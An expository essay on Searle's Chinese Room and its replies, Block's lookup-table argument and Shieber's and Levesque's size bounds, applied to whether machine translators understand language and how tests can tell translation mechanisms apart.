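Searle's room answers Chinese in Chinese, so to serve as a translator it would have to produce its output in a second language. An English speaker who operated a German-to-English room would soon pick up some German, because he could read the output. The thought experiment therefore requires two languages that the operator doesn't know, or a code that hides them.

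### Dneprov's stadium

"The Game", a Soviet science-fiction story, used such a code nineteen years before Searle's paper. Its author, the physicist Anatoly Mickevich, wrote under the name Anatoly Dneprov and had worked as a translator for Marshal Zhukov at the German surrender in 1945. Philosophers in Moscow rediscovered the story after one of them remembered its plot but not its author. *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (hardproblem.ru, 2018) includes an English translation.

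In the story, Professor Zarubin persuades 1,400 young mathematicians to spend a Sunday in Lenin Stadium playing a "purely mathematical game". They sit in numbered blocks, and each receives binary numbers from a neighbour, does a small calculation and passes the result on according to fixed rules. The narrator cuts each number down to its first four digits.

The next day, Zarubin asks whether any of the students know Portuguese. None of them do, and they laugh. He reads out a Portuguese sentence and tells them that they translated it into Russian the day before. In English, their translation reads: "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort", but it was garbled because someone left early. The students had been acting as the parts of a Soviet computer called the Ural. The Georgian delegation held the program, the Ukrainians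 held the grammar rules and the Russians held the dictionary, so the stadium was a rule-based translator of the kind researchers were trying to build at the time.

When Zarubin asks whether machines can think, the audience roars "No!" One student, Anton Golovin, objects that each of them had acted like a single neuron, and nobody thinks a single neuron has thoughts. Zarubin replies that the air over the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of them could detect. Golovin sits down, although Zarubin has ridiculed his objection without answering it.

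The story makes it easy to see that a process can produce a translation without any participant knowing the source language. These participants knew even less than the man in Searle's room, who at least knows that he is handling writing. One translated sentence cannot support Zarubin's further conclusion that even a perfect simulation of thinking would not be thinking.

Dneprov and Searle also disagree about brains. Azarov (2022), in *John Searle's Chinese Room, and Its Predecessor*, argues that Searle considers the brain a machine that can think, whereas Dneprov considers it part of an organism, which is not a machine. Dneprov would therefore have rejected artificial thought for a reason Searle did not share.

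### The system and the virtual mind

Golovin's objection, now called the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of characters, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took this position in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990).

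Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rule book and the characters, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. The man now contains the whole system but still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either. He added that the reply would attribute understanding to far too many things, including stomachs, since a stomach also takes things in, transforms them and passes them on, and at some level of description runs a program.

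Searle's answer about memorising the program relies on a person being able to do whatever any part of that person can do, which is not always true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from Jack Copeland, a philosopher and historian of computing. Parts of the brain solve tensor equations when someone catches a cricket ball, but most people who can catch cannot solve these equations. Similarly, part of Searle might understand Chinese even if Searle does not. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who has memorised the program to someone with two personalities.

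Searle had already considered a version of this. He replied that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese part knows only which squiggle follows which. The only reason to credit it with more is that it gives good answers, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are sufficient. He is right that the systems reply gives no positive reason to think that the system understands. But the reply does block the inference from the man's ignorance of Chinese to the system's, which Searle's argument needs.

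In 1990 Searle added an argument that depends less on the man in the room. Suppose the man gets bored and decides to treat the characters as chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as stock market predictions. Searle asked which meaning the system would then have, and answered that it has none of its own. A critic can reply that a long conversation in Chinese would make a very strange chess game, so its structure rules out most readings. But structure may not rule out all of them, and many critics have looked for meaning in the system's connections to the world instead.

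The systems reply is weak when applied to a rule-based translator. The translator's dictionary pairs the string *Frau* with the string "woman", and its rules rearrange strings. Anyone who says that the whole system understands German has to explain what the dictionary, rules and program do together, besides translating, that none of them does alone. Drawing conclusions from the parts is harder with a neural translator. Nobody assigned its components linguistic jobs, so finding that a single weight understands nothing is no more informative than finding that a single neuron in the brain understands nothing.

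A related proposal, the virtual mind reply, goes back to commentaries on Searle's paper by Marvin Minsky and by Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. On this view, a running program might create an agent distinct from both the operator and the machine, much as a games console creates characters. Cole developed the idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If people outside the room ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be about Searle. A single program could even answer as two speakers, one Chinese and one Korean, who have different memories and deny knowing each other's language. Cole concludes that if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it isn't the operator, so the operator's ignorance is no evidence that nobody does.

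Searle's remarks about the Chinese part of himself are also his answer to this objection, since he saw no reason beyond the outputs to suppose that a second mind exists. The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks Searle never dealt with the objection adequately. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that a disembodied understanding could arise from a person's calculations without affecting that person's consciousness. Cole's argument is conditional, however, so Penrose's doubt about whether such a mind exists doesn't refute it.

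A dedicated translator provides very little support for Cole's argument. If someone types "How tall are you?", it produces *Wie groß sind Sie?* It translates the question without saying anything about itself, and any beliefs its output expresses belong to whoever wrote the source text. This is equally true of Apertium and of an encoder-decoder network. An LLM that translates and also talks about itself comes closer to Cole's example, but the character it presents in conversation may be unrelated to how it translates.

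### Simulated brains and the Chinese gym

Other critics imagined the room running a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. If Searle denies that this system understands, it may seem that he must also deny that the speaker does. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in an enormous network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Chinese answers come out at the end, but Searle saw no understanding in the man, the pipes or the two together. In Searle's view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not their causal power to produce mental states.

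This reply is weaker than the original argument. In the room, Searle can report that he doesn't understand Chinese, but nobody can report what it is like to be the pipes, so the reader has to rely on a feeling that plumbing doesn't understand things. Pylyshyn challenged that feeling in 1980 by imagining surgeons who replace a person's brain cells one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view would at some point stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to say when that would happen or why nobody would notice.

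Searle also appealed to the difference between simulating something and duplicating it. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and a simulation of digestion cannot digest a pizza. But an artificial heart does pump blood, and a program that simulates a translator produces real translations. The argument therefore depends on whether understanding is more like rain or more like translating. The philosopher of mind David Chalmers proposes that simulating a property reproduces it when the property depends only on how a system's parts are organised. Searle thought that understanding also depends on biology, or on something with equivalent causal powers. Neither side has found a test that would decide between them.

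Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but held that his argument threatens only machines that manipulate symbols by rules. A neural network, they wrote, transforms vectors, and following rules for symbols is at most one of the skills it might learn. Searle replied with the "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English and who carry out the operations of a network's nodes and connections. He saw no way for the group to learn what a Chinese word means. He also pointed out that one person doing the steps in sequence can compute anything that a parallel network computes.

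Searle is right about that, and it applies to neural translators. A transformer does arithmetic on numbers of limited precision and runs as a program on digital chips. Copeland notes that some theoretical networks can compute things no ordinary computer can, but those networks have connection weights of unlimited precision, which no actual translator has. A small translation network might need about half a billion multiplications for the sentence about the woman and the book. One person doing a multiplication every ten seconds, without sleep, would finish in about 160 years. Dneprov's 1,400 students could finish in roughly six weeks if they divided the work perfectly. So if Searle's argument is sound for Apertium, it is also sound for a transformer.

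The gym is less persuasive than the room. Churchland and Churchland point out that no neuron understands English, although a whole brain does. They calculate that a gym on the scale of a human brain, with 10¹¹ neurons and about 10³ connections for each, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They expect that such a gym would think if someone assembled it, but they don't claim to know that it would.

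The operators' ignorance is also weaker evidence against understanding in the gym. In the room, the man doesn't know the meaning of the characters he handles, such as those that mean "hamburger" to Chinese readers. A person in the gym might only multiply 0.37 by −1.2, a step that has no meaning to miss. The philosopher Andy Clark made this distinction in 1991. He agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but thought that a system organised at the finer level of a neural network might.

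Churchland and Churchland attacked the axiom about syntax with a parallel case. Suppose that in the 1860s a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who had proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves, waved a magnet in a dark room. The room stayed dark, and the critic concluded that electricity and magnetism are not sufficient for light. The critic was wrong, because the room stayed dark only because a hand moves a magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to produce visible light. They consider the Chinese Room similarly misleading, since failing to see how rules for symbols could be sufficient for meaning does not show that they aren't.

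Searle rejected the comparison with light because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that scientists can investigate, whereas symbols as such have no effect except to produce the next step of the program. But a running program is also a physical process. Chalmers makes this point with a parody of Searle's argument: recipes are formal, form is not sufficient for crumbliness, so following a recipe cannot produce a crumbly cake. The parody shows that Searle's axiom applies more obviously to a program that isn't running than to a machine running one. Neither the parody nor Maxwell's success in explaining light shows that running a program produces understanding.

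### Robots, octopuses and text

People learn what hamburgers are by seeing and eating them. According to the robot reply, a computer with cameras, arms and legs could learn what its symbols mean in a similar way. Searle answered that the cameras would only give it more symbols. He imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese characters he receives come from a television camera and some of those he sends out move the legs. He doesn't know this, and he still doesn't understand any of the characters. He also noted that anyone who makes this reply gives up the claim he was attacking, that a program alone is enough for understanding, because the reply also requires causal contact with the world.

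Fodor accepted that point but thought the robot reply worked anyway. He argued that a man shuffling papers is the wrong kind of link between a camera and a symbol, but that this doesn't show every link is wrong. Many philosophers have since held that a state gets its meaning from its causal connections to things outside the system. Searle continued to tie meaning to consciousness, and building a better robot would not resolve this disagreement about the nature of meaning.

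A translation program without sensors would fail the robot reply's condition for understanding, which is causal contact with the things words refer to. Apertium has nothing that connects the words "woman" and "book" with actual women and books. An encoder-decoder network is trained on millions of paired sentences, which connect text only with other text.

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, and a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Such training supplies the strings but not the speakers' intentions or the things people are talking about.

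Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict what B will say. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can produce suitable praise. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus will fail because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

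Bender and Koller predict an observable failure, whereas Searle assumes from the start that his room gives perfect answers. GPT-2, the language model they tried on a similar emergency, gave useless replies. Current LLMs give sensible advice about bears, so the example no longer shows a practical limit. However, their training text contains far more about bears than two islanders would ever send each other, and an LLM that gives good advice could still lack meaning in the sense that Bender and Koller define. Many LLMs now learn from images and sound as well as text, so the original argument does not cover them. Searle would have regarded the images as more symbols, like those from the television camera.

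Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized part of the question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Text contains indirect clues to meaning, such as a line in a computer program asserting that two expressions are equal. They asked whether a learner that can check any number of such assertions could build representations that show which expressions have the same meaning. It can if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. For each expression, the learner goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and uses the first equal one as the representation. This method gives "2 + 2" and "1 + 3" the same representation without requiring any knowledge of what a number is.

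If an expression's value can change with context, a learner may be unable to work out from assertions which expressions mean the same thing. Suppose that "n is below the limit" has been true for every n tried so far. There might be a larger limit or none at all, and no finite number of checks can show that there is none. Merrill and colleagues prove that for some classes of languages, no algorithm can recover all the facts about sameness of meaning from assertions. Human languages depend heavily on context, as "pen" does in Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box. But the theorem concerns perfect recovery in the worst case, so it doesn't restrict how close to perfect a learner can get with ordinary German.

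Their result is particularly relevant to translation, where the main requirement is that the source and the output mean the same thing. A collection of translated sentences is in effect a huge list of claims that two sentences mean the same thing, most of them roughly true. A network could in principle learn from it that *der Frau* and "the woman" correspond without connecting either phrase to women. Good translation is therefore weak evidence against Bender and Koller, whose argument is about that missing connection.

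In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) question whether words must be connected to things in the world to have meaning. They argue that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. For example, "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists, and someone who knows how the phrase relates to energy, engines and impossibility knows most of what it means. They conclude that LLMs probably capture important aspects of meaning, but that we can determine this only from how a model's internal states relate to one another, not from its design, training text or objective.

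On this view, experiments on a neural translator's internal states can help settle whether it grasps what *Frau* means. A rule-based translator does badly by the same standard, because its dictionary gives English equivalents for *Frau* but doesn't connect women with people, age or marriage. Searle's point about chess is still a problem for Piantadosi and Hill, since the same network of relations might fit more than one subject. Someone who thinks meaning requires reference will also see conceptual role as only half of meaning. Discoveries about networks can't resolve this part of the disagreement, because it is about what to call "meaning".

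### Other minds

People infer one another's understanding from behaviour rather than observing it directly, so consistency seems to require the same inference for a computer that behaves in the same way. Searle thought this objection worth only a short reply. He was concerned with what we attribute to someone when we say that they understand, not with how we know that they do. The room was meant to show that the behaviour and the program can be present without understanding.

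Searle conceded that anyone would attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like a person if they knew nothing else about it, but would stop doing so on learning that a formal program accounted for everything it did. He thought we attribute minds to animals because of their behaviour and because they are made of similar stuff to us. Harnad, a cognitive scientist who defends Searle, proposes a test that requires a machine to behave like a person in the physical world as well as in conversation. He accepts that even a lookalike indistinguishable from himself might have no mind, but doesn't think anyone should worry about that possibility for long.

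The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem for Searle. Natural selection acts on what organisms do. If a creature without understanding could do everything that one with understanding does, selection could not favour the one that understands, and it becomes hard to explain why understanding evolved. Searle could answer that in animals the biology that produces intelligent behaviour happens to produce understanding too. That would explain how understanding arose, but understanding itself would still add nothing to what the animal can do.

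When a human interpreter translates the German sentence correctly, listeners assume that she understands it, and her other behaviour and her biology support that assumption. With Apertium, a developer can inspect every rule that applied and explain the output without referring to understanding. A neural translator is an intermediate case because its arithmetic is fully known but most of its organisation is not. Searle thinks the arithmetic is enough to rule out any claim that the translator understands by virtue of its program. Churchland and Churchland agree that behaviour is not a sufficient test, but they and Block think it matters which processes produce the behaviour. Unlike Searle, they therefore have a reason to examine a translator's internal processes before deciding whether it understands.

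### Capacity and experience

People who argue about machine understanding often mean different things by "understanding". It can mean a capacity to use a sentence correctly, draw conclusions from it, explain it and notice when something is wrong with it. Observers can test for this capacity, which comes in degrees. Understanding can also mean the conscious experience of a sentence making sense. Searle's 1980 argument mainly concerned a third sense, intentionality, the property by which a thought is about something. He later linked intentionality to consciousness, and by 2010 he was describing the Chinese Room as proof that a program is not sufficient for either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support the conclusion about consciousness.

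Capacity and experience can be separated, at least in thought. The encyclopedia imagines someone who hears "What is the sum of 5 and 7?" and consciously experiences the question as being about 10 and 14, but answers "12" every time. In the sense of capacity, this person understands the question. People also say that toddlers and dogs understand some words, usually without a theory of what toddlers and dogs experience.

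Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He said he understood French less well than English and German less well than French, but that the computer's understanding was zero. That is hard to accept if understanding is a capacity, because the room can, by stipulation, discuss any subject in Chinese. His claim makes sense only if understanding means intentionality or experience. Defenders of machine understanding usually mean the capacity, so both sides can be right.

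*A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*, an essay from late 2022, is a defence of this sort that uses translation as evidence. It follows Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is in most cases its use in the language, and treats understanding as the flexible ability to perform many linguistic tasks at close to human level. It argues that word vectors already go beyond syntax because they record how people use words. For example, subtracting "male" from the vector for "king" and adding "female" gives a result close to "queen". The essay also cites a 2018 system whose Chinese–English translations matched professional ones when judges saw single sentences, though not when they saw whole documents.

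The essay's criticism of the room is that a man with fixed rules would be helpless if an unfamiliar character arrived, whereas networks adapt to new input. Many rule-based translators indeed cannot translate a word missing from their dictionaries, while a neural translator can break the word into pieces and attempt it. But Searle stipulates that his rule book produces good answers to everything, and a network's weights are also fixed while it translates. The argument from translation quality is similarly weak, because Searle denies that any level of performance is sufficient for understanding. It counts against him only for a reader who already accepts that meaning is use.

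The essay stopped short of crediting any system of its time with understanding, mainly because language models still made elementary mistakes with negation and could not switch between tasks as people do. Today's LLMs are far better at both, so by the essay's criteria the case for them is now much stronger. In an earlier defence, from 2002, Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt agreed with Searle that passing a conversation test does not logically guarantee understanding. But they maintained that some actual programs meet the ordinary criteria for it, and that this is easier to verify for programs than for people because anyone can see how a program works. That advantage is much clearer for Apertium than for a neural network.

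Even if understanding means capacity, translation tests only a small part of it. Someone who understands the sentence about the woman and the book can say who has the book now. Apertium tags her as the receiver but cannot answer that question. An encoder-decoder network trained only to translate would turn the question into German instead of answering it. An LLM can answer it and many others, and its right and wrong answers provide much more evidence about its capacity than its translations alone.

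Translations are hardly evidence of experience unless experience improves translation in a way that nothing else could. The system's own answers are not much help either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT answered in 2024 that it understood English words, then agreed a few questions later that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. An LLM learns from text in which people say that they understand things and text in which they say that computers don't, and its developers can train it to give either answer.

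## Lookup tables and what behaviour can rule out

The philosopher Ned Block argued that no number of good answers could establish that a machine understands language. His counterexample is a machine that replies sensibly in every conversation but only looks up its replies. The translation equivalent is a program that stores a finished English sentence for every German one. Neither could exist, because both would need far too much storage, so good behaviour can still rule out some mechanisms.

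### Block's conversation machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against a view based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The view holds that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

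He imagines every conversation that people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of these conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the next sentence of one of them. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956, in a passage that Shieber (2006) quotes in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*

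The machine would give sensible replies for an hour, whatever the judge typed, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". Any jokes it made would be its programmers' work. Block compared it to someone who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. In a footnote, he added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced its list, because the main problem is how elementary its processing is.

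Block concluded that psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it, is true. Two systems could behave identically, in both actual and counterfactual circumstances, while one is fully intelligent and the other not at all. So weak equivalence to an intelligent person would not guarantee intelligence. Block did not require an intelligent system to work the way people do. He thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but had very different psychological mechanisms. His argument rules out at least one kind of processing as intelligent but leaves many others open.

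Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If he is right, the example supports a version of behaviourism, and there may be "chaos inside", in Wittgenstein's phrase, as far as psychology is concerned.

A tester could notice that the machine has no information about events after the programmers finished, and that it cannot reply once its hour is up. Block had already answered that an intelligent castaway would not know the news either, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. A behaviourist can still appeal to what the machine would do if the test went on, and Block can respond by lengthening the list. The remaining disagreement is about whether a limit that always falls just after the test ends is part of the machine's behaviour.

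### What Block and Searle would learn from looking inside

Block and Searle both deny that good answers are sufficient for understanding or intelligence, and Block mentions someone who memorises replies in Chinese while understanding only English. But they would draw different conclusions from inspecting the mechanism. Searle's Chinese Room argument applies to every program, so for him no program found inside a system would show that it understands. Block objects to one kind of program. In a footnote on Searle, he claims that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. He regards others as unintelligent because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among our mental states.

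On Block's view, a developer who opened a translator and found only a list of sentences could conclude that it was not intelligent. If its internal states were related to one another as a human translator's are, that would count in favour of its intelligence. Block admitted that he could say little about the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, except that it might involve abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. His account is therefore clearer about what rules intelligence out than about what establishes it.

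### How long a memorising machine could last

Block knew that his machine was too big to build. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block argued that the machine only had to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which a single conceivable counterexample can refute.

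Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepts that reply but thinks it does little harm to the Turing test in practice. If speech carries β bits of information per second, there are about 2^(βt) different things a judge could say in t seconds. A machine that stores a reply to each of them in N bits of memory can therefore last no longer than

t = log₂ N / β

The length of text a lookup table can cover grows only with the logarithm of its memory, so even an enormous table covers very little. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, allowed the machine 10²⁰⁰ bits, more than he estimated the whole observable universe could hold. English carries about one bit per character, so this memory would cover roughly 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

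Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, repeated the calculation for several machines. He assumed 200 words a minute at five bits each, which makes β about 16.7. At first he allowed one bit per Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across.

| Memorising machine | Longest test |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, with instant access to every reply | 36.6 seconds |
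| Same density, but signals travel at the speed of light | 27.1 seconds |
| Also limited by surface area, as work on quantum gravity suggests | about 18 seconds |
| One mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The speed of light matters because a reply stored more than 27 light-seconds away cannot arrive within 27 seconds. Making the universe ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds to the first figure. Shieber says in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a short summary of his own work, that a test of a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all".

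A judge hears only a few conversations, so Shieber also needed a way to infer a general capacity from them. He showed in 2007 that a machine able to pass no more than half of all possible tests has at most an e^(−k/16) chance of passing three-quarters of k tests drawn at random. That limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Real judges don't choose their questions at random, but Shieber expects judges who adapt their questions to do even better.

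Shieber then proposed that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had considered a similar amendment in 1981 and said that accepting it meant conceding his point, since it places a condition on internal processing. Block also imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. Its memory may not need to grow exponentially, yet arguably it is computing trajectories, not thinking. Block acknowledged that his argument for this was incomplete. Still, Shieber's calculations show only that a system that passes is not a memorising machine, and a further argument is needed to show that the system is intelligent.

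### A rule book for addition

The computer scientist Hector Levesque argued against Searle using a simpler task. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009), a person who cannot add sits in a room with a book. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person hands back the totals.

Book A has a chapter for every possible first number, a section for every second number, and so on through all twenty, with the total printed under the last number. Someone who followed Book A, or even memorised it, would give correct totals without adding. But the book would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even if the universe had 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, a generous figure that Levesque allows, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ totals. A partial copy would be useless, because with 10²⁰ entries, which he considered the limit of what anyone could then build, the chance of finding a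 random list in the book is 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

Book B is only a pamphlet, with a ten-by-ten table that gives a two-digit number for each pair of digits, and instructions for using the table on longer numbers. The person starts with the rightmost column, works down its twenty digits, writes the last digit of the result and carries the rest into the next column. Levesque grants that the person might not realise this is addition, but maintains that anyone who learns Book B has learned how to add.

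A method can use a large table and still count as addition. Book C uses a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and the person adds the numbers in the list one at a time to a running total. Levesque counts this as addition too, because it is ordinary column addition with ten-digit blocks in place of single digits. Looking up one pair in a single step would not count, since that doesn't show how to handle a longer list. For him, adding means taking numbers apart, looking up simple sums and combining the results in a way that extends to any list.

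Levesque concludes that no usable book could produce a long, unrestricted conversation in Chinese without teaching its reader Chinese. His calculation supports only the weaker conclusion that a usable book could not be a list of conversations, which Searle never required it to be. Whether a compact rule book would give its reader an understanding of Chinese depends on whether Chinese is like addition, where the skill may consist only of following a suitable procedure. Levesque says that we can only speak vaguely about what the book for Chinese would contain. Even for addition, the totals don't show whether the person is using Book B or Book C.

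### Could the table itself be intelligent?

Block, Shieber and Levesque all assume that a lookup table is unintelligent. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, questioned this in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He first estimated the table's size for messages of up to 500 characters. Even when he restricted judges mainly to the 10,000 most common words, there were about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn, so an interview of fifty exchanges would need well over 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries. He doubted that any short list of programming tricks could shrink the table much, and thought that anyone who managed it would be doing serious research on language.

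He then asked where the replies would come from. If actors invented them in advance, the judge would in effect be talking to the actors with a delay, so McDermott disqualifies such a table. But suppose that a program could model Aunt Bertha's mind, as much of cognitive science assumes is possible. A compiler could turn that program into a table through a series of changes, none of which affects what the program does. One such change, called loop unrolling, replaces a loop with copies of its contents:

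```
repeat 3 times: A      becomes      A; A; A
```

In an hour the program can run its main loop only a limited number of times. The compiler could therefore unroll the whole loop into a huge set of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that". McDermott finds no plausible step at which the program would stop being intelligent. He concludes that nobody can simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent, because it might be an optimised version of an intelligent program.

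Many small changes can add up to a large one, however. To fill in the replies, the compiler also has to work out the model's reply to every possible message, so any thinking may have taken place before the judge arrived. McDermott disqualified the actors' table for that same reason. He answers that the compiler's changes are mindless, but together they must carry out the computation that the model would have done. His argument does more to weaken Block's confidence in the toaster comparison than to support the claim that a table is intelligent.

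McDermott also points out that a tree of possible conversations shows only which state follows which. Almost any complex program that runs for an hour does so without repeating a state, so its possible histories also form a tree. A good model of Aunt Bertha's mind would fit the same diagram as a stored list, and the diagram would not show how either gets from one state to the next.

### Counting sentences for a translator

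A lookup table of whole sentences can be practical when there are few sentences. With ten givers, ten receivers, ten objects and ten verbs, the pattern of "I gave the woman the book" produces 10,000 sentences, and a phone could store a translation of each. Translating all of them correctly therefore does not rule out a lookup table.

Longer sentences change this quickly. If a sentence has twenty positions and ten suitable words for each, there are 10²⁰ possible sentences, a small fraction of Miller's estimate. A model with 10¹² parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even if each stored translation took up only one bit, the model would have room for about one sentence in six million. At Shieber's five bits per word, a twenty-word translation would need about 100 bits.

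If a tester draws 100 of these sentences at random, the chance that a table of one-bit translations contains even one of them is about 1 in 60,000. The argument also holds for an imperfect translator, since a table that covered only half of the sentences would still need 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. A translator that does reasonably well on arbitrary new sentences therefore can't be using a whole-sentence table.

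Correct translations can rule out a lookup table only if the test sentences are new and varied. A stored list could do well on ordinary correspondence, which is full of lines like "Thank you for your message", or on a published test, which may have been in the model's training data along with its translations.

Storing fragments takes much less room than storing whole sentences. If each word in the twenty-position pattern could be translated by itself, 200 entries would cover all 10²⁰ sentences. If each translation also depended on the word before, 1,910 entries would be enough. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has 9 × 10⁸ possible pairs, which the model could easily store, but 2.7 × 10¹³ possible triples, which is too many. Most triples never occur in real text, though, so a store of the common ones could still supply much of a translation, as it does in phrase-based translation.

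Shortcuts take up even less space. The last-word program for *aufhören* needs only a line or two of code. The two parsers that translate the verb correctly are also compact, so we can't use a size limit to choose between them. Good translations of new sentences show that a system combines smaller pieces somehow, but we can't tell from the sentence count what the pieces are or how the system combines them.

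### Bounds on time and training data

The same reasoning works for resources other than storage. Suppose that every mechanism in some class C needs at least R_C of a resource to produce a certain behaviour, and that a system produces the behaviour with only R. Then

if R < R_C, the system's mechanism is not in C.

Tests provide evidence of the behaviour, and engineers can usually say what R is. R_C is harder to establish because it requires a proof that no member of the class could produce the behaviour with less. For lookup tables, this is easy to prove by counting entries. Nobody has a comparable proof for most other mechanisms, which is why tables are the standard example.

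Time limits can rule out exhaustive search. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ possible outputs of twenty tokens. A computer scoring 10¹⁸ of them every second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10³⁶. A translator that answers within seconds therefore cannot be comparing every possible translation, and beam search keeps only a handful of candidates at each step. Block quotes Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, who held that the task of intelligence is to avert this exponential growth in search.

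Training data limits how many translations a network can memorise, even if its memory is unlimited. If the network learned only from a billion sentence pairs, it can have memorised translations for at most one in 10¹¹ of the sentences in the twenty-position pattern. If it translates the others correctly, it must be doing something besides recalling whole sentences. A tester using this argument needs to know what text the network was trained on, but not how many parameters it has. Companies often keep the training text secret too, so the safest test sentences are newly written ones.

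Each of these bounds makes finite testing more informative, as the limit on internal states does in Moore's theorem. But a bound that excludes one class may not exclude another. For example, a thousand random sentences might include very few in which the last-word shortcut gives the wrong answer.

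## Translation tests designed to tell mechanisms apart

When limits on storage and time cannot distinguish two mechanisms, such as a parser and the last-word shortcut for *aufhören*, a tester can sometimes tell them apart using sentences that the two would translate differently.

### Weighing hypotheses by their predictions

Suppose that ten test sentences each contain a word with two meanings. One hypothesis, H₁, is that the translator uses the rest of the sentence to choose between them, and will be right with probability 0.95. Another, H₂, is that it picks a meaning at random and will be right with probability 0.5. The translator gets all ten right. The chance of that is about 0.6 under H₁ and 0.001 under H₂, and the ratio of the two, called the likelihood ratio, is

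(0.95 / 0.5)¹⁰ = 1.9¹⁰ ≈ 613

The results therefore favour H₁ by about 600 to 1. Bayes' rule combines this with whatever the tester believed beforehand:

P(H₁ | results) / P(H₂ | results) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × ∏ᵢ P(resultᵢ | H₁) / P(resultᵢ | H₂)

Someone who first thought H₂ was a hundred times more likely than H₁ should now think H₁ is about six times more likely than H₂. With nine right answers and one wrong one, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.9⁹ × (0.05 / 0.5), or about 32.

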